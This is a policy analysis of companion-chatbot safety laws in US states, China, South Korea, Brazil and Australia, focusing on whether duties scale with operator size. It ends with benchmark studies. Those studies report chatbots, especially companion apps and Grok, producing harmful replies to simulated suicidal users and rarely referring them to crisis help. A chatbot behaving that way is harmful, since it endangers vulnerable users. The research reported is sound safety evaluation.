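US states have mostly given small chatbot operators the same safety duties as large ones, exempting them at most from outside checks, as product law does for small toy makers. The first companion chatbot laws in California and New York have no size threshold. California legislators added independent audits in 2026 but postponed them until 2032 for operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Bills in Utah and Nebraska would have covered only chatbots with at least one million monthly active users. Utah's bill failed, and Nebraska enacted a different chatbot law.

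### The first laws in California and New York

California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbot operators with even one user in California. Its scope depends on what the chatbot does rather than the size of the operator. The law covers only chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, and it excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help, as well as video game characters that can discuss only the game. A game studio of any size can therefore stay outside the law by restricting what its characters talk about.

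From July 2027, every operator must file an annual report, which cannot include its number of users. When the state's Office of Suicide Prevention posts the data online, readers will not be able to tell whether 500 referrals came from ten thousand users or ten million. A user count would help them interpret the data, even though no duty depends on it.

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an operator as any person or business that operates or provides an AI companion for a user, again with no minimum size. But it defines a companion more narrowly than California does. The system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. A general assistant that never asks about the user's feelings unprompted could fall outside the New York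 law and still be a companion chatbot in California.

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025), an AI companion must have a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and refers the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. The word "reasonable" may allow the state to expect more of a large company than of a small one, but companies of every size must have a protocol. Mitrani reports in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that penalties can reach $15,000 a day, which is more than the roughly €8,200 a day earned by Service B, the companion app with 12 staff.

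#### New York's second law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second, broader law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, which LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* calls a short turnaround for companies. The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation and adapts to the user, so it includes general assistants. Operators must use an approved method to establish that a user is not a minor before providing any of twelve "unsafe" features. These include claiming to be human, flattering the user, and drawing on health information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier.

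An operator can avoid checking ages by removing these features for everyone. That might suit a small firm, but it is not easy. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, flattery arises when developers train a model on human feedback. An operator that rents its model can switch off the memory but has much less control over the flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the prohibitions are broadly worded and that it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and forbidden behaviour begins. Working that out is a fixed cost that will most burden firms without their own lawyers.

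The exemptions depend on the chatbot's purpose. A customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so a small shop that puts an unrestricted general model on its website would be covered. The law also requires courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit liability, for example through a small subsidiary, and this would frustrate recovery.

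### Twelve states and no minimum size

Three of the twelve state companion chatbot laws, those of California, Hawaii and New York, were in force by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. New York's October law left the total at twelve states. Gluck and Fryc also list chatbot laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah, which Tobey and colleagues do not count as companion laws.

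Tobey and colleagues found exceptions for business tools or narrow functions in every state except Hawaii, but they describe none for small operators. The definitions of an operator are also broad. Washington's definition covers any person, partnership, corporation or entity that makes a companion chatbot available or controls access to it (Washington State Legislature), and the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) describes Oregon's in the same terms.

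All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help, but some versions cost more to follow than others. Washington accepts "automated or human-mediated responses", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), so an operator can make the referral with software alone. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a procedure for escalating repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon operators must use clinical expertise to design this procedure. A large company can employ a clinician, while a small one would probably have to buy the design from a supplier or consultant.

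Penalties can favour large companies even when the duties are equal. Nebraska's Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, as introduced, set civil penalties of at least $1,000 per violation but no more than $500,000 per operator. The maximum is about a seventh of Service B's yearly revenue. For Service A, the general assistant with billions in revenue, it would be too small to influence safety decisions.

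### Utah and Nebraska bills with size thresholds

Utah's HB 286 would have required a published child protection plan, but only from a company that passed three size tests. Under the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the company had to meet all of these conditions:

- It had trained an AI model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a measure of the computing power used.
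- It and its affiliates had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.
- It operated a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least one million monthly active users.

The user threshold probably made little difference, because few companies that met the first two conditions would have run a chatbot with fewer users. The computing test mattered far more, because a companion app with 20 million users would not have needed a child protection plan if its operator had rented the model from someone else. Goldman and Miers's advice to combine several measures would have worked badly here, since training a large model is a poor indicator of how dangerous a companion app is.

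HB 286 would have set stricter incident-reporting rules than the enacted state laws, but only for the few companies it covered. A company would have had 15 days to tell a state office if its chatbot treated a minor in a way that, if a human had done it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress. Each report would have described a particular failure, while California's annual report gives only a total. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

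The bill died when the legislative session closed in March 2026. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports that the White House had called it "unfixable" and links the opposition to the administration's preference for federal rules. The bill's failure is therefore poor evidence against the thresholds. KSL also reports that a separate companion chatbot bill, HB 438, passed the Utah House by 68 votes to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate. Utah still has one form of help for small firms, the Learning Lab, which lets companies test AI products under state oversight without immediately facing the usual fines. The state can therefore monitor a small operator instead of exempting it.

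As introduced, Nebraska's LB 1083 also set its threshold at one million monthly active users. But its duties would have fallen on large chatbot providers as well as large AI developers, according to the Legislature's news report. A popular companion app could therefore have been covered even if it used another company's model. A legislative committee statement conflicts with the bill's text, giving the threshold as 10 million monthly users in the US. Service B would have been exempt under the committee's figure, but perhaps not under the bill's if the state counted its 2 million users worldwide.

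The Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1083* proposed to replace the whole bill with a "Saving Human Connection Act". The state's enacted chatbot rules came from another bill, LB 1185. According to BillSponsor's *Nebraska Legislature Bill 525* (2026), legislators added parts of LB 1185 to LB 525, which the governor approved on 14 April 2026.

### Where one million users and $500 million came from

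Both numbers had appeared in California laws about other problems. The state's AI Transparency Act of 2024 applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users. It requires them to help people recognise AI-generated images, video and audio, for example by offering a free detection tool. User count is a sensible measure for that purpose because a widely used image generator can fill the internet with convincing fakes, whereas a private conversation with a suicidal user doesn't spread that way. A federal platform bill that Goldman and Miers discussed had already used one million monthly visitors in 2021, before there was chatbot legislation.

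The $500 million figure appears in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI models (the most powerful ones), enacted in September 2025. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that exceed this revenue and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping someone kill more than 50 people. Utah's bill used the same revenue and computing thresholds and a similar definition of catastrophe. New York adopted the revenue figure in March 2026, when it amended its frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

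A revenue test fits frontier models fairly well, since training one is so expensive that most developers have a lot of money. It fits companion apps less well, because a firm can rent a model and attract millions of users without earning much. Neither California law dealt with people in distress, so neither threshold was set by estimating how large a service must be before a crisis protocol is worthwhile. Legislators seem to have borrowed familiar figures. This is convenient for companies that already track them, but it gives no reason to think that a chatbot with 900,000 users needs fewer safeguards than a larger one.

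### Adam's Law

SB 1119, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2026, used the revenue figure more selectively. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with other bills on children's internet use.

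#### Who owes the duties

Adam's Law covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. It excludes universities and colleges whose chatbots are available only for educational settings, and any organisation whose chatbot is available only to its staff or contractors for work. The law therefore covers a one-person companion app open to the public but not a staff-only work chatbot at a bank with 50,000 employees.

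An operator's duties depend more on whether it admits children than on its size. Every operator must either determine users' ages, usually from a signal sent by the user's device or app store, or give all users the law's protections for children. An operator that determines ages and excludes minors must publish how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other duties. SB 243 still requires it to have a crisis protocol for adults.

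From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must do the following, whatever its revenue:

- Assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.
- Refer children who need it to a crisis service. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a helpline.
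- Turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
- Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in the child or discouraging the child from seeking help.
- Test with children and parents, by 1 January 2028 and every two years afterwards, whether they can find and use the safety features.

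Several provisions lower the fixed cost of compliance. One risk assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots, and an operator can reuse an assessment made for another law if it is similar enough. An operator may rely on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) if it explains why it ran no other tests. Operators can also choose between notifying a parent and connecting a child to a helpline, which helps small firms because software can offer the connection. Testing the interface with children and parents is harder to do cheaply, because a firm has to recruit participants and run sessions whether its app has a thousand users or a million. The law does not exempt small operators from this testing or reduce it for them.

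Adam's Law requires less incident reporting than its supporters' summary suggests. Operators must give outsiders a way to report safety problems to them, and the attorney general must set up a public complaints system by 2028. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, but it does not have to tell the state. A family or a journalist might report it, though they are less likely to notice a pattern on an obscure app than on ChatGPT.

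#### Audits and the revenue exemption

The independent audit is the only duty in Adam's Law that depends on revenue. Operators that admit children must have their compliance audited by 1 January 2029 or before they first release a companion chatbot, whichever is later. They must repeat the audit every two years, and before releasing a substantial modification that increases the risk to children. Operators send a summary to the attorney general and publish a shorter one.

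An operator is exempt from the audits until 1 January 2032 if its gross revenue in the previous calendar year was below $500 million. The enacted law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on what happens to another bill, AB 1405, but both include the exemption. The revenue threshold allowed legislators to bring back the audits they had dropped from SB 243 a year earlier.

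The limit is very high for a measure meant to help startups. It is more than 300 times the revenue limit for small toy makers, and a company with $400 million in revenue can usually afford an auditor. The exemption refers only to the operator's own revenue. Utah's bill and the EU's Digital Services Act count affiliated companies together, but this section of Adam's Law doesn't mention affiliates. A large company might therefore postpone its audits by putting a companion app in a subsidiary with modest revenue.

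California's exemption gives existing small firms several years to prepare for audits, but firms that enter the market after it ends get none of the phase-in time that Goldman and Miers recommended. A firm that launches its first companion chatbot for children in 2033, for example, will need an audit before it has any users.

#### The dispute over cost

American Innovators Network, which represents startups and developers, objected to an earlier version of the bill, arguing that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would impose disproportionate costs on young companies. TechNet, a trade association, added that outside audits are expensive, expose sensitive information and do not necessarily make products safer than thorough internal testing would. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said that European audit rules had led to continuous auditing.

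Supporters replied mainly with evidence of harm. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued that dangerous conversations were not isolated incidents, that companies had profited while users suffered, and that independent audits would make them accountable. Buffy Wicks, one of the bill's authors, said after its passage that they had negotiated for months and "held the line on the essential safeguards". These arguments support audits but do not address the startups' point that an audit costs a small firm more per user.

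The startups got much of what they wanted in the final text. Legislators replaced yearly risk assessments with assessments before each new or substantially modified release, spaced the audits two years apart and postponed them for all but the largest companies. They kept the crisis protocol, the default settings and the limits on harmful responses for every operator that admits children. This follows the economic argument quite closely, since audits have a much higher fixed cost than default settings.

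TechNet's comparison with internal testing is weaker for the exempt firms. A company with a dozen staff may have no internal testing team, so an outside audit could be the only thorough check its chatbot gets. Until 2032, the state must rely on complaints to learn about most of these firms. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature described the market as "several leading companies and thousands of knockoffs", and the revenue test probably exempts nearly all the knockoffs.

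TechNet also complained that the bill and SB 243 imposed overlapping rules for minors. Legislators responded in part by deleting SB 243's separate rules, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break. They set no later date for the deletion, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacement duties begin. SB 243's crisis protocol stays in force throughout.

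### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could replace these state laws with a single set of rules, and it would then have to decide whether duties should depend on an operator's size. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot operators to verify users' ages. As introduced, it applies to anyone who makes a chatbot available to people in the United States, with no minimum number of users. Verifying every user's age would be a heavier duty than any in SB 243, and it would apply even to small operators of general-purpose chatbots without companion features.

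Gluck and Fryc record that by August 2026 the House had passed another federal bill, the KIDS Act, which would require regular notices telling users of all ages that a chatbot is not human. Committees had approved two more, Senator Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. But Congress was still doing little to regulate AI in late October, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

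President Donald Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. His executive order of December 2025 told federal officials to challenge some state AI laws in court and to propose a national law that would pre-empt (override) them. Under the order, the proposal should not pre-empt state protections for children. That exception would leave much of Adam's Law and New York's second law in place, but it offers less protection to crisis protocols for adults. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, and states have continued to legislate. In their 2026 tracker, Gluck and Fryc had counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November.

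A size exemption would matter more in a federal law that overrode state laws. If Utah had exempted apps with fewer than one million users, California could still have required those apps to protect Californians. If Congress did the same and barred states from adding their own rules, users of those apps might have no crisis protocol anywhere in the country.

### Services A and B under the US rules

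The table assumes that both services have users in the relevant state.

| Law or bill | Service A, general assistant | Service B, companion app |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Covered if it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Covered |
| New York's first law | Covered only if it has all three companion features | Covered if it has all three, as many companion apps do |
| New York's second law | Covered | Covered |
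| Adam's Law, safety duties | Most apply if it admits children | Most apply if it admits children |
| Adam's Law, audits | From 2029 if it admits children | From 2032 if it admits children |
| Utah's HB 286 (failed) | Covered if its owner trained a large enough model | Exempt |

Service A meets every size threshold, so its duties depend on what it can do and who is allowed to use it. An assistant that remembers its users and discusses their personal lives could easily count as a companion chatbot under California law, even if its owner markets it for office work.

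Service B has less than 1 per cent of the revenue at which audits begin in 2029, but its other duties are almost the same as Service A's. If its 500,000 US users are spread in proportion to the population, nearly 60,000 live in California. If 5 per cent of those are children, a single negligent violation affecting all of them could cost the firm up to $5,000 per child, or about $14 million, roughly four times its yearly revenue. The penalty grows with the number of children affected, so an app with 20 Californian children would face a maximum of $100,000 for the same violation.

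Service B's cheapest response may be to exclude under-18s. It would then avoid the risk assessment, default settings, interface tests and eventual audit, leaving only its age checks and its duties under SB 243, which include the crisis protocol and the annual report. Children who got past the age checks would use an app without the safeguards California designed for them.

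## User thresholds in China, South Korea, Brazil and Australia

China has had a user threshold for companion chatbots since 15 July 2026, whereas Utah and Nebraska did not enact their proposed thresholds of one million users. A Chinese operator owes the main safety duties from its first user and must also assess the service's safety once it reaches 100,000 monthly active users. South Korea and Brazil use size thresholds for narrower purposes, while Australia sorts chatbots by risk.

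### China's measures on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the measures with four other government departments on 10 April 2026. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, they cover services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and offer the public "continuous emotional interaction". They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools unless these involve such interaction.

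That boundary matters more than any user count, because a service outside it has no duties under the measures. The December 2025 draft omitted the word "continuous", and Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, thought the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot. They describe a more precise test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, under which a conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style.

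The law firm Han Kun (2026) lists five circumstances in which an operator must assess its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator:

- It launches a human-like service or adds related functions.
- New technology leads to a major change in the service.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- There are security risks that may affect national security, the public interest or similar concerns.
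- Another circumstance specified by the authorities arises.

The operator carries out the assessment itself. It must examine its safeguards, training data, handling of crises and complaints, and the number and ages of its users. Provincial regulators review the reports on paper each year and can inspect the operator.

Meeting either user threshold is enough, but a service reaches the registration threshold first only if fewer than one in ten of its registered users are active in a month. The registration threshold therefore mainly brings in services with many dormant accounts.

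### What the user count adds to a launch assessment

Every new service needs an assessment at launch, so the threshold does not exempt small operators at that stage. It is mainly useful because it requires a second assessment once there is evidence from actual use. Before launch, an operator can describe its distress detector but cannot know how many users will be children, how long conversations will last or what users will complain about. For example, an app designed for lonely adults may become popular with fourteen-year-olds.

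In its analysis of the draft, which had the same threshold, Han Kun (2025) noted that it is fairly easy to tell whether a service has enough users, while the meaning of a "major change" is open to interpretation. An operator that alters its characters a little each week could argue that no single update was major, but it would still meet the user threshold once it had 100,000 active users.

The user threshold also makes it clear that popular chatbots launched before July 2026 need an assessment, even though the measures have no separate transitional rule for them.

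The weakness is that the measures set no interval for repeating the assessment. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) interprets the duty as arising when a service reaches either number. On that reading, an app could grow from 100,000 users to 50 million without having to repeat the assessment, as long as none of the other circumstances arose. A second threshold at, say, 10 million users would close this gap.

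China's threshold of 100,000 users equals about one in 14,000 of its population, while the Digital Services Act's top tier begins at one in ten of the EU's. A low threshold makes sense for a repeat assessment because the operator has already paid to design the tests and write the first report.

### Duties at any size, in the draft and the final text

The measures require every operator to collect users' ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the operator must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. Operators must also identify children and switch them to a mode with protections such as time limits. All of these duties apply regardless of how many users the service has.

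Size affects how much an operator must do, because its moderation staff and technology must suit the type and scale of the service and the characteristics of its users. This resembles the UK's proportionality rule. Several duties changed between China's draft, which Geopolitechs translated in *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, and the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
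|---|---|---|
| User threshold | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active | The same |
| Suicidal users | A person takes over the conversation, and the operator alerts a contact | The operator intervenes and alerts a contact |
| Children | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives under 18, and parental consent for other human-like services under 14 |
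| Major safety risks | Restrict the service, keep records and tell the authorities | Restrict the service and keep records |
| Penalties in the measures themselves | Warnings, correction orders and suspension | The same, plus fines of up to RMB 200,000 |

Requiring a person to take over the conversation in a crisis would have been the hardest duty for a small firm. Singer and Sheehan called it "logistically complicated" and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum's warning that a stranger suddenly joining a private conversation could make the crisis worse. The regulators could have kept some form of human review for the largest services, but they removed the takeover requirement for everyone, including operators with hundreds of millions of users.

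The final text also weakens incident reporting. It drops the general duty for operators to tell the authorities when they find a major safety risk. Operators must still submit an assessment if the risk may affect the public interest, but the final text no longer expressly includes risks to individuals' rights in that requirement. The draft would have more clearly covered a chatbot that encouraged one person to self-harm.

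The new fines do not rise with a company's revenue. The maximum, about US$30,000, applies when a violation has harmed someone's life or health and no other law sets the penalty. That amount is small for a large company, although regulators can also order a service to close.

### Large platforms withdrew and smaller apps continued

The first effects of the measures did not follow the user threshold. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, the two largest consumer AI apps, shut down their user-built characters around the day the measures took effect. Doubao had about 345 million monthly active users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million. Tencent's Yuanbao had already removed its characters on 30 June, while smaller apps kept running.

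Doubao's notice attributed the closure to a product adjustment, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026). Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told the newspaper that the closure was closely connected with the characters' long-term memory and assigned personalities, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

A general assistant can drop its characters and keep most of its business, but a companion app cannot. The smaller apps' survival therefore does not prove that they were breaking the rules, which still allow companions for adults. Still, Just Security warns that users may move to apps that are slow to comply. The user threshold could help, because an app that grew from 40,000 to 120,000 active users after Doubao's closure would owe an assessment even if it had not changed its software.

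Not all users moved to small companies' apps. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its own companion app, Maoxiang. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July, the app "may" require age verification. Children can get around China's identity checks by registering with an adult's ID or phone number. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it. This should make obscure apps easier to catch, but it will not show whether a particular user is a child.

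### South Korea's test for foreign companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses size to decide which foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in the country. The US government's International Trade Administration explains that a company without a local entity may need one if it meets any of these conditions:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least KRW 1 trillion ($662 million).
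- Its revenue from AI services was at least KRW 10 billion ($6.6 million).
- It averaged at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year.
- It has received a fine for defying an order from the science ministry to suspend or correct something.

The representative is legally responsible for responding to government inquiries and safety reports, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Revenue indicates whether a company can afford a representative, and daily users indicate how many people in the country depend on the service. A daily average also gives more weight to habitual use, since someone who talks to a companion every day adds thirty times as much to it as someone who opens the companion once a month. A monthly count includes each of them once.

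IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that these thresholds shield all but the largest technology companies. That claim is overstated, because a company is covered if it meets any one of them, and a company with $6.6 million in AI revenue is hardly one of the largest. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* notes that the AI revenue threshold was new, while the other two resembled those in the country's privacy law.

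ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) proposes removing the revenue and user thresholds and applying stricter oversight only to systems designated as high impact, whether the provider is foreign or domestic. The argument is good for safeguards but weaker for representatives, because a regulator may need to question a company before it can tell how dangerous its system is. The condition about defied orders has a similar problem. It applies to companies of any size, but a small foreign company does not need a representative in South Korea to receive orders until it has ignored one.

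The maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is KRW 30 million (about $21,000), which is 0.003 per cent of the revenue threshold in the first condition.

### Brazil counts children and Australia assesses risk

Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, Law 15.211 of 2025, requires online services that are aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them to publish a report every six months if they have more than one million registered users of that age in Brazil. The report covers matters such as complaints, moderation and how the company assesses risks to children. The law's basic duties to protect children apply regardless of how many young users a service has.

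Of the four countries' measures, the count of child users is the closest to the harm that the law is meant to prevent. A service with 1.5 million child users must report even if children are a small part of its audience, while an office assistant with 20 million adult users need not. But the count depends on the operator knowing which users are children. An operator that accepts false birthdates will count too few and may avoid reporting, while a careful competitor with the same audience has to publish reports. An estimate based on surveys of children would be harder for an operator to keep low.

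Brazil also uses user numbers to set fines for companies with no revenue. The maximum fine is normally 10 per cent of the corporate group's Brazilian revenue, but for a company with no revenue the fine is R$10 to R$1,000 per registered user, up to R$50 million per violation. A popular free chatbot can therefore face a substantial penalty.

Australia's industry codes set duties based on what a service can do. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered codes covering companion chatbots in September 2025, and they took effect in March 2026. Operators assess the risk that a chatbot will give children material such as pornography or encouragement to self-harm. Higher-risk services have stronger duties, which can include age assurance.

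A risk test avoids treating a large homework tool as more dangerous than a small sexual companion app, but it leaves more to the operator's judgement. A firm without safety specialists may underestimate the risk of what its chatbot will say after hours of conversation. A test that focuses on prohibited material can also miss a chatbot whose polite replies make a child dependent on it.

### Service B in each country

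The table assumes that Service B, the companion app with 12 staff and €3 million in revenue, has all 2 million of its monthly users in the country concerned. For South Korea, it also assumes that the firm is foreign and has no local office.

| Country | What the measure stands for | Result for Service B |
|---|---|---|
| China | Reach | Must assess its safety, with 20 times the monthly threshold |
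| South Korea | Ability to pay, reach and past conduct | Probably needs no representative |
| Brazil | Number of children exposed | Probably publishes no reports |
| Australia | Dangerous functions | Depends on what its characters can say and do |

In China, the crisis duty might take more work than the assessment. If one in 10,000 users clearly expressed a suicidal intention each month (an invented rate), Service B would have to alert 200 guardians or emergency contacts a month, or nearly seven a day. Software could send the alerts, but a false alarm would disclose a private conversation to a relative, so a careful firm would want a person to check first.

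In South Korea, Service B's revenue is too low to meet either financial test. It would reach one million daily users only if its average monthly user opened the app on half the days of the month. That is possible for a companion app, so a small firm could need a representative because its users are so attached to the app.

Brazil's threshold is based on registered children, whose number could be much higher than the number active in a month. If 5 per cent of Service B's registered users were under 18, it would need more than 20 million registered users before it had to publish reports. In Australia, the same firm could have to check users' ages with only 2,000 users if its characters engaged in sexual conversations.

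## Tests and usage data: does risk per user depend on the size of the service?

Bradford's break-even formula assumes that every user faces the same risk, whatever the size of the service. Nobody appears to have tested that assumption directly for chatbots. The most closely related studies suggest that the kind of product matters more than the number of users, and that companion apps handle crises badly whether large or small.

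### What a fair test would need

A fair test would send the same crisis conversations to large and small services. Clinicians would grade the replies without knowing which service produced them, and researchers would record how many users each service had. Each size group would need to include both companion chatbots and general assistants. Otherwise, if a small companion chatbot did worse than ChatGPT, the cause could be its size or its design. Some of the apps should share an underlying model, so that researchers could separate the model's effect from the effect of the product built on it.

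The number of services tested matters more than the number of conversations. A thousand conversations with six products would measure risk in those six well, but would give only six data points for judging the effect of size.

Commercial incentives favour testing the largest services. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, a benchmark in which clinicians write the scenarios and trained psychologists hold long conversations with each chatbot. The leading AI labs pay its maker, Mpathic, for advice. A firm like Service B, the companion app with 12 staff, is less likely to be a customer.

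### Companion apps and general assistants

Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, came closest to this design. They chose 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots, leaving out pornographic ones and those made for mental health. One researcher played a teenager in three situations (suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use), which produced 75 transcripts. Two paediatricians graded the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

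| | 10 general assistants | 15 companions |
|---|---|---|
| Median monthly visits | 152 million | 1.8 million |
| Clinically appropriate reply | 83% | 22% |
| Recognised that the user needed further care | 90% | 40% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73% | 11% |
| Had a published policy on self-harm | 100% | 47% |

The difference in quality is large, but the typical assistant also had about 85 times as many visits as the typical companion, so either size or type could explain the results. The groups overlap slightly in size, since a quarter of the companions had at least 19.8 million visits and a quarter of the assistants had 13 million or fewer. Comparing the popular companions with the less popular assistants would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison would include only about four companions and two or three assistants.

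*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, run for Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. It covered six products, with Character.AI tested in three versions. An AI model played six suicidal people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. The person was thinking about suicide in half of the conversations and had a plan in the other half. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviours in the replies, such as glorifying suicide or giving instructions.

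| Product | Type | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | Companion | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | Companion | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | Companion | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 82.5% |
| Replika | Companion | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General assistant | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | 16.7% |
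| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10.0% |

Grok's results show that neither the size of a service nor its type reliably predicts how safe it is. Grok did about as badly as the companions, although it is a general assistant and had 17.8 per cent of the US chatbot market in January 2026. When the simulated user had a plan, every Grok conversation contained at least five harmful behaviours.

Larger services were not consistently safer within each type either. Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.5, although ChatGPT has a far larger audience than Claude. Replika did better than all three versions of Character.AI, although Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted about 80 times as many web visits to Character.AI as to Replika. These comparisons cover too few companies to rule out some effect of size.

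The results are less certain than the percentages make them look. Six experts reviewed the grading definitions, but an AI model from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-5.5, graded the conversations. The simulated users were written to sound Singaporean, and some models may understand Singlish better than others. Liao and colleagues also could not determine whether the failures came from training, product design or operators' instructions to the model.

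Still, the results of the two tests agree on the most basic duty, which is to refer users to crisis help. Liao and colleagues found that companions did this in 5.4 per cent of cases, compared with 82.9 per cent for general assistants. The companions often sounded sympathetic, so a user might not notice that the referral was missing.

### Separating size from product and model

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 questions to 16 platforms on which users publish characters. The smallest platform had about 500,000 monthly visits and the largest more than 100 million. The questions covered subjects such as fraud, illegal activities and hate, so the results are only indirect evidence about crises.

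On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent of the questions. Joyland had the highest unsafe rate, about 80 per cent, and 6.4 million monthly visits. LoveScape had the lowest, just under 39 per cent, and 17.2 million monthly visits. Both are in the middle of the size range, so a user threshold could easily treat them alike even though Joyland gave unsafe answers about twice as often.

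Popularity may even make a character riskier. The most popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of these. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safeguards could make popular characters less appealing, which would give a growing platform a reason to avoid such safeguards.

Wei and colleagues also tested ten general-purpose models, seven of which anyone can download. All ten gave unsafe answers to fewer than a quarter of the questions, a lower rate than even the safest platform's. A small firm that used one of these models unaltered might therefore have done better on this test than platforms with millions of users. Wei and colleagues think that training the platforms' models for role-play and sexual content may have weakened their safeguards. If so, the danger comes from product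 choices that firms of any size can make.

Some faults come from the model itself, so every operator that rents the model gets them, whatever its size. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots matched experts reasonably well when the risk of suicide was very low or very high, but models from several families consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between.

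#### Apps made for mental health

Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025), in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, tested 29 chatbot apps that offer mental health support. They used prompts based on a standard clinical scale, with each prompt suggesting a higher risk of suicide than the last. None of the apps gave an adequate response. Fifteen met a relaxed standard for a marginal response, and the other 14 were inadequate.

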